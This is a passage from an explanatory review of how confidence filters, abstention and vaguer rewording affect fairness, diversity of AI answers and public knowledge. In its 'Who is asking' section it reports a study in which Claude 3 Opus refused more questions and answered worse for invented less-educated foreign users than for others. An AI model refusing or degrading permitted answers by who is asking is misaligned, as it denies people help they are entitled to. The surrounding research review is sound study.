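Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, fewer than half of the answers for the worst group were right before any abstention, so the decline in that group's accuracy fits the theorem. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

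To judge whether abstention favored some groups, the researchers compared each classifier with an imaginary one that ignores groups. At every threshold, the imaginary classifier gives as many right and wrong answers as the real one, but picks them at random. It therefore keeps the same share of right answers in every group, and the same share of wrong ones. If the first two groups in the invented example are equal in size, the group-blind classifier would keep 53% of the right answers and 19% of the wrong ones in each. The weaker group's accuracy would then be 86%, compared with the real classifier's 82%.

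On the real datasets, the classifiers did substantially worse for the worst group than this group-blind comparison. They must have kept a smaller share of that group's right answers, a larger share of its wrong ones, or both. Another of the proofs helps explain why. Classifiers drop answers with confidence near zero first. If 20% of the worst group's answers are wrong and 5% of everyone else's are, the proportion of these borderline answers must be at least four times as high in the worst group as among everyone else for that group to do as well as it would under the group-blind classifier at every threshold.

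Jones and colleagues tried to equalize accuracy before any abstention by retraining the classifiers to minimize the error of whichever group was doing worst. Abstention then raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at about the group-blind rate, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs training examples labelled by group. The researchers also chose datasets already known for misleading cues, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

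### Tests on language models

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention with three small language models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The error rate among answered questions was allowed to reach 10%. A single threshold for all questions usually kept errors within that limit, but it exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions shifted moderately.

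The study then set thresholds so that easy, medium and hard questions would each stay within the 10% error limit. No trial with Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 70% to 48%. The error rate among answered questions was only about 2%. Much of the drop therefore came from cautious statistics. The groups were levels of difficulty based on the model's own confidence. The single threshold still failed when another model's score defined the groups, but the test does not show what would happen across groups of people or topics.

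The language study by Yao and colleagues gives some support to equalizing accuracy first. They tested an older classifier that a developer had trained on examples in all 51 languages. Among requests it answered correctly in both languages, English's advantage was only 1.8 points, compared with 8.6 to 11.7 for the three general models. But it got up to 13.9% of the requests it accepted in a language wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the others. The classifier also differed in design, so its training may not be the only cause.

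Unequal accuracy explained only part of the gap. When Yao and colleagues recalculated the acceptance rates as if 75% of answers were right in every language, the rate for English was still about 7 to 9 percentage points higher.

Like most such tests, these use broad groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence-based abstention also has a disparate impact on small subgroups, which tests of broad groups can miss. The biography experiments are an exception because they use 77 overlapping subgroups.

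### Withholding predictions from decision-makers

When a classifier abstains, the person who takes over may not treat every group alike either. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyzed this problem under UK law using two hypothetical cases, a lender deciding on loans and a judge considering how likely an offender is to reoffend. In each case, a model predicts high or low risk, and the system intervenes when the entropy of the prediction is too high. With a limit of 0.8 bits, for example, it would intervene whenever the predicted probability of high risk was between 24% and 76%.

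The intervention can either hide the uncertain prediction, so the lender or judge decides without it (*selective abstention*), or show the prediction with a yellow warning flag (*selective friction*).

Past discrimination can leave some groups with thin credit records, making predictions about them less certain. A model that abstains when it is uncertain would then send more of their applications to manual review, which is slower and depends more on the individual loan officer. The threshold does not refer to any group, so Sargeant and colleagues think it is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. The greater legal risk is indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but would have to explain why less discriminatory options,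 such as recalibration, group-specific thresholds or a warning flag, would not be enough.

The analysis favors the warning flag on legal grounds because the flag keeps the prediction available. It is less clear that the flag improves decisions. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most of lenders' overrides of a model are either no better than random or favor people who are already advantaged. They also describe a Wisconsin case in which the state's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score at sentencing if it came with five written warnings. The warnings probably do little, because judges have limited means to evaluate the score.

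A lender who receives no prediction at least knows that it is missing and can look into the case. A pruned answer doesn't show that anything is missing, so nobody steps in to check. The legal argument also applies less well to pruning, because it concerns decisions about people who are seeking a service or facing a court, and Zelma Wilson is doing neither. It might apply to users if a service withheld more from members of a protected group, but Sargeant and colleagues do not discuss such a case.

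### Who is asking

Models can also withhold an answer from one user and give it to another. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of 1,000 science questions that two models from 2024 answered correctly.

| User's biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
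|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| American, more education | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| American, less education | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Iranian, more education | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Iranian, less education | 69.3% | 95.4% |

Claude 3 Opus also declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with less education, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. In many of these refusals, it wrote that it could not answer confidently "based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B did not refuse these users more often.

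GPT-4's science score did fall, to 93% or 94%, with another set of biographies of less educated users, and all three models did worse for such users on questions about common misconceptions. The size of the effect varied widely between models, and all three are now old. GPT-4 also wrote many of the biographies, some from a prompt asking for a "very uneducated" person, and few real users would introduce themselves that way.

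Later studies suggest that stating an identity has a smaller or different effect than these figures imply. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models prompts about race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the instruction was in African American Vernacular English instead, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the Wikipedia text each prompt was based on, though more negative in tone.

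*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five newer models on everyday questions, where a good answer had to include certain critical points such as a safety warning. When the system stored one fact about the user, such as having left school at 15, having a low income or speaking English as a second language, the share of answers missing a critical point rose by at most 8 percentage points, and most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. A stored preference for "short, simple answers" had a much larger effect, raising the share from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

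How a user writes can affect the quality of AI answers, even if the user states no identity. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that 34 open models gave lower-quality answers to less fluent English prompts. Quality rose by only 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five for each additional point on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports a much larger loss on exam questions. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% correctly in standard English, but 69% to 74% in versions representing second-language speakers with five different first languages.

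None of these experiments pruned answers, but they show that the drafts a filter receives may differ from user to user. Tests of the filter's effects should therefore vary the person asking as well as the subject.

### Three standards of equal treatment

Developers could require a filter to treat groups equally in at least three ways. It could delete the same share of claims about each group, keep the same share of true claims about each, or leave the same error rate among the claims that remain. These standards conflict when drafts about one group are less accurate than drafts about another.

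Suppose a model makes 100 claims about a well-documented community, 90 of them true, and 100 about a poorly documented one, 60 of them true. The developer keeps the filter's threshold fixed for the first community and adjusts it for the second to meet each fairness standard in turn.

| Community and standard | True claims kept | False claims kept | Claims deleted | Retention of true claims | Remaining error rate |
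|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 72 | 2 | 26 | 80% | 3% |
| Poorly documented, equal deletion | 54 | 20 | 26 | 90% | 27% |
| Poorly documented, equal retention | 48 | 8 | 44 | 80% | 14% |
| Poorly documented, equal error | 36 | 1 | 63 | 60% | 3% |

No row for the second community meets more than one standard. The reason is visible in the formula for the remaining error rate, where a is the share of draft claims that are true, r is retention of true claims and f is the share of false claims that survive:

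**Remaining error rate** = (1 − a) × f ÷ (a × r + (1 − a) × f)

If pruning keeps the same share of true claims (r) and of false claims (f) for both communities, the one with the lower initial accuracy (a) ends up with more errors. For the second community to match the first on both retention and error, f would have to fall from 20% to about 3% while r stayed at 80%. The confidence score would have to be much better at catching false claims about the community that the model knows less about. In the tests in other languages, however, scores separated right from wrong answers less well than in English.

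Equal deletion is the easiest standard to check, because it doesn't require knowing which claims are true, but the hardest to justify, because even a perfect filter would fail it. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, show that equal abstention at every threshold requires scores that are statistically independent of the group. They tested models that match images to text on the Waterbirds photos. Scoring by how far the top category's score exceeded the second's produced abstention gaps between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as scoring by the top category alone. Using the top category alone treated the groups more evenly but made more errors overall.

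Equal retention matches the test for bias used from the start and protects knowledge about the second community. Equal error lets readers trust what they see to the same degree, whatever the subject. Its drawback is that the disadvantaged groups end up with less text or fewer accepted answers, as in the biography and language experiments.

Criminal justice has a similar dispute. Sargeant and colleagues note that COMPAS, the risk score in the Wisconsin case, satisfies one kind of calibration across ethnic groups, while some scholars argue that fairness instead requires equal rates of false alarms and missed cases.

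A developer can also achieve any kind of equality by making the better-off group worse off. Deleting more true claims about the well-documented community until it, too, kept only 60% would equalize retention, but readers would learn nothing more about the other community. Setting a minimum level of retention and a maximum error rate for every group would avoid this, though a filter with poor scores may be unable to meet both. Improving the draft, the repair that worked for Jones and colleagues, is better still. If 90 of the 100 claims about the second community were true and the scores worked equally well for both communities, one threshold would satisfy all three standards.

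### Whether omission wrongs people as knowers

The case for equal retention is partly moral. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *epistemic injustice* for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. According to *Equity Bias* (2026), she distinguishes two main forms. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience.

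*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) extends the idea to systems that produce text and images. Of its four categories, unequal access to information and knowledge is the closest to pruning. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) describes an example of omission from social media, where campaigns of false reports have led platforms to remove a disproportionate amount of health information by and for transgender people. The paper argues that such removals deprive readers of the information and deny the people who supplied it recognition as knowers.

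Applied to pruning, the argument needs four premises:

1. It wrongs people to give their knowledge less credit than it deserves for reasons unrelated to its truth.
2. A confidence score gives or denies credit in this sense, because it determines which claims readers see.
3. Scores are lower for true claims from or about some communities, because the training text contains few documents about them or in their language.
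4. That shortage results partly from earlier exclusion, for example by publishers and archives that ignored the community.

If all four hold, pruning continues the exclusion and wrongs those communities even though no one intends it.

The first premise is broader than Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice, which requires prejudice, and a filter has no prejudice in the ordinary sense. Defenders can reply that a practice may be unjust if it repeatedly disadvantages the same people and its operators could correct it. That is plausible, but then the wrong is the developer's failure to act, not the score.

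The second premise also departs from ordinary testimony, because the filter assesses a sentence that the model wrote, and possibly no one from the community ever said it. In the earlier example of Rahima, the weaver, the testimony comes from the Bengali newspapers. Deleting a correct claim that the model learned from them has much the same effect on readers as ignoring the newspapers, but deleting a guess about Rahima does the newspapers no injustice, even if the guess is right.

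The third premise is empirical, and the evidence for it varies. Yao and colleagues measured the effect across languages in sorting tasks, but the evidence about obscure people is mostly indirect.

The fourth premise is the most restrictive. Wilson is obscure largely because few architects are famous. A low score for her city hall is a loss to readers, but it is not clearly an injustice to her. The argument is stronger for a language community whose newspapers developers never collected, or a group whose history officials kept out of the records. A study that sorted subjects only by page views would group these cases together, so it could show unequal retention but not injustice in this sense.

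### When a false statement does more harm

Keeping more claims also keeps more errors, and false statements can harm a small community too. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a religious group with 3,000 members forbids its children to see doctors. If it said this about Catholics, most readers would know it was false, and thousands of pages would contradict it. But few outsiders know anything about the smaller group, and its members may never see the answer. The error could affect how teachers, employers or officials treat them.

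The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that users in the Global South who ask about local people and places often get answers that are invented or based on Western perspectives.

A common argument against silent omission is weaker for small communities. Cahyono points out that a reader can check a false statement against a source, while an omission leaves nothing to check. That is a good reason to show more about a well-documented subject. But for a small community, there may be no source that an outsider can find or read, so a false statement can be almost as hard to detect as an omission.

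The idea of epistemic injustice does not clearly favor keeping claims either. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* counts both misrepresenting the experiences of marginalized people and obstructing access to information as injustices. A filter would protect the religious group from misrepresentation by deleting the false claim about doctors, but it would contribute to obstructing access to information if it also deleted true claims about the group's beliefs.

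In the table of three standards, moving the poorly documented community from equal error to equal retention restores 12 true claims and lets through 7 more false ones. That is worthwhile if a false claim does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a true claim does good. Moving on to equal deletion restores only 6 more true claims and lets through 12 more false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does less than half as much harm as a true one does good.

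The acceptable ratio of false claims to true ones depends on the kind of claim. Naming the wrong architect for a town hall does little harm, and the right name may be recorded almost nowhere else, so a low confidence threshold for keeping such claims makes sense. The harm from a false accusation against a named person or a small group could outweigh the benefit of many true claims about buildings. A developer could therefore set the threshold by how much harm a claim would do if it were false, and ask members of the community which errors they consider most harmful.

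## How varied AI answers are, and what repeated narrowing could do to public knowledge

If an AI answer omits the fact that Zelma Wilson designed the Ojai City Hall, a reader might still learn it from another answer or a web page. The omission matters more if every answer leaves it out and people stop looking elsewhere. The long-run effect of pruning therefore depends on how much AI answers vary, and on whether their omissions spread into what people write and what later models learn.

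### Measuring the variety of claims

A simple count of different claims is a poor measure of variety, because a claim that appears once adds as much as a claim that appears in every answer. *Hill-Shannon diversity*, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat, also takes account of how common each claim is. If p₁, p₂ and so on are each claim's share of all the claims made:

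**Hill-Shannon diversity** = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

The score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Four claims with equal shares score 4. Four claims with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 score about 3.6, because the sum inside the inner brackets is −1.28. If pruning deletes the two rarest claims, the shares of the other two rise to 0.57 and 0.43, and the score drops to about 2.0.

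The diversity score doesn't measure whether claims are true. If the two rarest claims were made up, deleting them would reduce diversity by just as much and improve the answers. A test of pruning can therefore measure diversity in addition to how many true claims remain, but not instead.

### Seventy million claims on 155 topics

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Three were OpenAI models, and the rest came from the open Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers sent each model 200 requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about democracy", both with and without retrieval. Programs then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. For comparison, the researchers did the same with the top 40 Google results for each topic.

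In every family except Qwen, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones. GPT-5 was the most varied, with an average score of 2,621, but the web pages scored 3,110, or 18.7% higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the method of equalizing the samples tended to understate the web pages' variety.

Retrieval raised the variety score by about 660 points, from an average of 940 without it. Large models scored about 190 points lower than medium-sized ones, and small models scored about 220 points higher. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so keep repeating the same claims. But they did not check whether the claims were true, and small models make more mistakes, so some of the extra variety may be errors.

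The rise in variety over time is evidence against a steady narrowing of AI answers. Developers were making some models more cautious during this period. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, declined far more factual questions than o4-mini, yet GPT-5, from the same generation, gave the most varied answers in this study. Caution on difficult questions can evidently coexist with variety in essays on familiar topics. The study offers little evidence about obscure subjects, because it included only topics with an English Wikipedia article of at least middling quality.

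The gains from retrieval were larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from most of the other seven countries. The researchers searched from the US, and gains were larger for countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73).

They then compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones. The other three showed no significant difference. The requests were in English, so this result does not show what a person asking in Hindi or Korean would read.

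None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a filter, but the totals allow a rough estimate of what a strict one could do. The responses averaged about 41 claims each. If a filter kept only claims that appear in at least half of the responses about a topic, no more than 82 different claims could remain, because 82 claims that each appear in half of the responses already add up to 41 per response. The diversity score could then be no higher than 82, compared with GPT-5's 2,621. A real filter would keep more, because it would compare answers to the same request and accept looser matches. Even so, most of the measured variety comes from claims that few answers share, and frequency scoring tends to delete those claims.

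### Famous physicists and familiar proofs

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, 2026) compared AI answers with lists of possible answers. They asked ten models for a well-known physicist in six formats, such as an article or a poem, and repeated each request 100 times. Together, the models named 70 of the 1,077 physicists on a Wikipedia list, or 6%. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles. For other professions, the share named ranged from 2% of composers to 24% of women philosophers.

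These percentages partly reflect the length of the lists. Wikipedia's list of composers has 4,983 names, most of them unfamiliar to the general public, and the request was for someone well known.

The researchers also tested mathematical proofs, where an answer's fame is a weaker reason to repeat it. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models gave only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist. For another theorem, though, OpenAI's models preferred one standard approach and Google's preferred another, so a student who tried both companies' models could see two proofs.

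Users can recover much of the missing variety by asking for it. Ten separate requests produced an average of 2.9 different valid names, while a single conversation in which the user kept asking for a different person produced 8.2. The models could therefore supply many more names than they usually gave, and no filter had caused the narrowness.

A frequency filter could block this remedy. If it scored each new name by how often it appeared in answers to the original request, it would delete the unusual names the user had just asked for. Some checking is still useful, though. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked for names while ruling out earlier ones, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a small model, were invalid, either because the person did not exist or did not belong to the profession.

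### A model of knowledge collapse

*Knowledge collapse* is a progressive narrowing of the information that people have and consider worth seeking. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, explored how it might happen with a simulation of 25 people. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas near the center and rare ones in the tails. Each of the 100 rounds works as follows:

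1. Each person chooses to learn an idea from the full curve, to learn one from AI at a lower cost, or to learn nothing. The AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the center, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve.
2. The 100 most recently learned ideas, smoothed into a curve of their own, make up public knowledge.
3. People earn more when their idea moves public knowledge closer to the full curve. They use the results of earlier rounds to judge which source is worth paying for.
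4. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and takes current public knowledge to be the full range of what there is to know. The limits on what AI offers move inward to match.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the full curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI cost as much as the full curve, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half price.

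Once most people in the simulation rely on AI, a rare idea earns more because it does more to correct public knowledge, which gives them a reason to resist the narrowing. When they learned quickly from earlier rounds, this incentive offset much of the effect of cheap AI.

The results also depend heavily on the assumptions about generational turnover and how much the AI leaves out. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails but did not keep getting worse. When the AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the center, or about 5% of the curve, the effect was minimal. A stricter confidence threshold would correspond to a tighter limit on what the AI offers, but nobody has measured where a real filter's cutoff falls on the curve, which Peterson describes as a metaphor.

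The simulation contains no false ideas, which is its most important omission for judging pruning. Every idea in its tails is worth knowing, so leaving any out can only do harm. Real drafts contain both rare truths and rare errors, and a filter that removed mostly errors could bring public knowledge closer to the truth.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar present a second model, which leads to a similar outcome through a different mechanism. They assume that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case, for instance, learns about the patient and contributes slightly to medicine. If AI supplies the answer, the patient may do just as well, but the contribution to medicine is lost.

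According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, an economics research center, moderately accurate AI can leave society better off in this model, while very accurate AI can push shared knowledge so low that it does not recover. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse occurs only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. By this reasoning, even a perfect filter could add to the problem, because more reliable answers would give people less reason to investigate for themselves.

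### What pruning would need to feed such a loop

Suppose filters remove the claim about the city hall from most answers about Wilson. This would reduce public knowledge only if many people relied on those answers without looking further. Different companies' filters would also have to remove the same claim, or people could find it by switching products. Later models would also have to train on the pruned answers or retrieve them from pages. The claim would then become rarer in the text that models use, score lower, and disappear from even more answers.

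The first condition is only partly met. AI answers reach very large audiences, but none of the documented commercial filters deletes individual claims because the model has low confidence in them. There is also little direct evidence that errors and omissions in AI answers carry over into what people believe.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this kind of influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the group's forecasts from just before the launch with those from February 2023 or soon after. The forecasts had moved toward AI models' forecasts, but a general movement toward the correct outcome explained the change.

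This is weak evidence that people are immune. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered ChatGPT's first months, when few people would have relied on it. The Metaculus forecasts were also much more accurate than the models' own, so these forecasters had less reason than most people to copy the models.

### Whether different systems omit the same claims

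Similar filters are more likely than independent ones to all delete the same true claim. If five filters each have a 60% chance of deleting a true claim and decide independently, all five delete it about 8% of the time. If they use the same scores and thresholds, all five delete it 60% of the time.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related result that Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021. Even if a scoring rule is the best choice for each organization, society can be worse off when they all use it, because their failures then coincide.

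AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters in earlier research. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had shared no information.

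*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models can agree "too much" only relative to some expected level of agreement. Some questions are hard for all models, and how researchers account for this can drastically change their conclusions about excess agreement.

Similar models can also produce different filters. The two checkers compared in *Verify with Caution* were almost equally accurate, but on some datasets they mostly flagged different claims. No study seems to have run several companies' pruning systems on the same drafts and counted the true claims that all of them deleted.

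Differences between models may also slow the loop. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. Each group started with the same total amount of Wikipedia text, divided equally among its models. The models wrote new text, the researchers pooled and reshuffled it, and each model trained on its share. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models predicted original Wikipedia text.

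A single model did best at first, because the data wasn't split among several models, but it deteriorated quickly. Groups of four had the best average over all ten rounds. Groups of 16 started badly but improved, and they did best when the researchers used larger models. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own output but can learn something from the output of a model that started with different text. Adding 10% original text in each round slowed the deterioration but barely changed the best number of models.

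The experiment supports keeping a variety of models, but it measured how well the models predicted text, not which facts survived, and it used no filters. The models were also tiny by current standards. If the result extends to pruning, several companies with different thresholds and training text would do less long-run damage than one dominant company, even if each deleted as many true claims as the dominant one would.

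### AI answers as training text

AI-written text is now common on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 with two detection programs and corrected for their errors. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

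The share was 11.6% on the sites best connected to other well-linked sites and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. These less connected sites may be among the few that record facts about obscure local subjects. But AI may also help their owners publish facts they would never otherwise have written down. The estimates include pages that a person wrote and AI only edited, and they do not show whether any page came from a pruned answer.

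New pages do not necessarily erase old ones. Suppose 10 of the 40 web pages about Wilson mention the city hall, and then 40 AI-written pages appear that omit it. The share that mention it falls from 25% to 12.5%, but the original ten pages remain. Kandpal and colleagues found that recall improves with the number of relevant documents, so a later model could still learn the fact, though it might mention the city hall less often and give it a lower frequency score. The fact is more likely to be lost if site owners replace their old pages with AI-written versions, or if developers' quality filters discard the ten pages.

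### AI answers as sources

Retrieval could feed AI-written text back into AI answers much faster because it requires no new training. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) used a detection program to check the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. The program classified 38.9% of the pages as at least partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

They ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to see where this could lead. In the most realistic version, a model answers a question ten times from a pool of real web pages, then expands one of the answers into an article that joins the pool. The search tool picks passages from the enlarged pool, the model answers again, and the process repeats for up to 30 rounds.

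Druck and Smith count answers as collapsed when all ten list the same items or, for questions that don't ask for a list, when the answers in every pair they compare are paraphrases of each other. Across all versions, 79.6% of the simulations ended in collapse. In the largest set, 742 questions that compare things such as products or restaurants, the share with collapsed answers rose from 7% before any AI article joined the pool to 74% at the end.

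Items that few answers mentioned at the start dropped out most often. For a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, one streamer appeared in only two of the first ten answers. After five rounds in a version that replaced the original pages one by one, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. But even items that appeared in every answer at the start disappeared 7% to 10% of the time, and nine repeats of the Twitch question ended with different lists.

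In one comparison, models cited 38.9% of the articles they had written, but only 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. Their own articles answered the question more directly, but models still cited them more often when the researchers compared only pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance.

The simulations probably exaggerate how fast this happens, because nobody else publishes anything while the model's articles accumulate. They also do not show that real search products are collapsing. Druck and Smith have some commercial interest in the subject, since they work for Graphite, which has a tool for tracking AI answers. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of retrieval may not last. Wright and colleagues warn that retrieval could stop adding variety if AI-written text comes to dominate the sources.

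These simulations collapsed without any pruning. A frequency filter would probably speed up the collapse, because it would delete rarely mentioned items before they could enter an article. But the same loop can spread errors. If an answer includes an invented building for Wilson and someone publishes it, a later search can return that page as evidence, and a checker that relies on documents will approve the claim. Deleting the invention from the first answer would prevent this. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by running the simulation with and without a filter, on subjects whose facts they have already verified, and counting the true and false claims that remain after each round.

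## Alternatives to deleting a claim

Instead of deleting a low-scoring claim, a system can reword it in vaguer terms, keep it and state the doubt, or present it beside a competing account and name the sources of both. These options all keep information that pruning would remove, but they can still serve obscure subjects and minority accounts worse than well-known subjects and majority accounts. A developer who prefers to prune can at least measure what the filter removes before release.

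### Saying something less specific

A model that is unsure of an exact date may still know the decade. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use such partial knowledge in a procedure they call *selective abstraction*:

1. The model writes a draft and splits it into claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, such as "born in Warsaw, Poland", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and scores each one.
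4. The system keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold. If none does, it drops the claim.
5. The model writes a new answer from what remains.

The researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. A program checked the claims against Wikipedia. To measure how much information an answer kept, they counted how many entries in Wikidata fit each claim. For claims about people:

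**Information in a claim** = 1 − ln(people who fit the claim) ÷ ln(all people in the database)

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

Raising the threshold removes information and should also remove errors. The researchers plotted the error rate against the share of information kept and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. The table shows how much smaller the area was when claims were made vaguer instead of deleted.

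| Model | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10% | 10% |

The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies, where the area fell from 11.64 to 7.49. The percentages are relative reductions in that area, so this result doesn't mean that 36% fewer answers contained errors.

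In a separate test, language models rated the edited answer more useful than the original draft in 58 of 100 pairs, and the draft more useful in 21. But for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, they rated the draft more useful in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited answer in only 3. Its drafts often contained few errors to remove, so the lost detail mattered more.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, also found that making claims vaguer was only slightly better than deleting them when the drafts were already good. They used 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 had written for LongFact, and the evidence supported 92% of them. Their score gives 1 point for a supported claim, 0.6 for a supported vaguer version, 0 for an omission and −1 for anything unsupported. The drafts averaged 0.846, compared with 0.902 after deletion and 0.913 after vaguer rewording.

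The difference is small because deletion kept about 99% of the supported claims, which left few to recover. Of the 882 claims that deletion removed, vaguer wording restored about 260 in a weaker form, and the evidence supported roughly 245 of those (calculated from the reported rates). A score that separated true claims from false ones this well would make most alternatives to deletion unnecessary. The scores in the earlier biography experiments were much weaker, so vaguer wording would have more to recover there.

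### What vagueness removes

Models seem to know general facts even about very obscure subjects. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) had an older Google model answer the same question several times and then state what its answers had in common. The share of exactly right answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular. When the researchers also accepted correct but less specific answers, accuracy leveled off instead.

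Some of those general answers may be guesses. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can guess "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name without any other information about the person. Such a guess is often right, but the reader could have made it from the name alone.

The loss matters most for claims that set a subject apart. "Zelma Wilson designed the Ojai City Hall" fits one person, so it scores 1 on the information measure. If 1,000 people in the database have designed a city hall, "Wilson designed a city hall" scores 0.58. By this measure, the vaguer claim keeps more than half of the information, but it no longer distinguishes her from 999 other people. The retention figure can therefore be high even for a biography that could describe almost any architect.

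This can happen to famous people too. In one example from Goren and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims were unsupported. At a threshold of 98, the error rate fell to 17%, but the text kept only 18% of its information and no longer mentioned *The Philadelphia Story*. It ended with the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." At a threshold of 75, the text still mentioned the film, but it also kept the false claim that Cukor directed *Bringing Up Baby*, which Howard Hawks directed.

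Goren and colleagues did not compare famous and obscure subjects. If true claims about obscure subjects score lower, the procedure would make more of them vague, just as pruning would delete more of them. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, warn of this risk for people and regions that get little coverage in the training text. They trained four models to give the most specific answer on which at least 16 of 20 sampled answers agreed. For one small model, accuracy on dates of birth and death rose from 38% to 70%. But on new kinds of questions, generic answers such as "an author" still won more comparisons than they lost against every trained model. The comparisons ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error.

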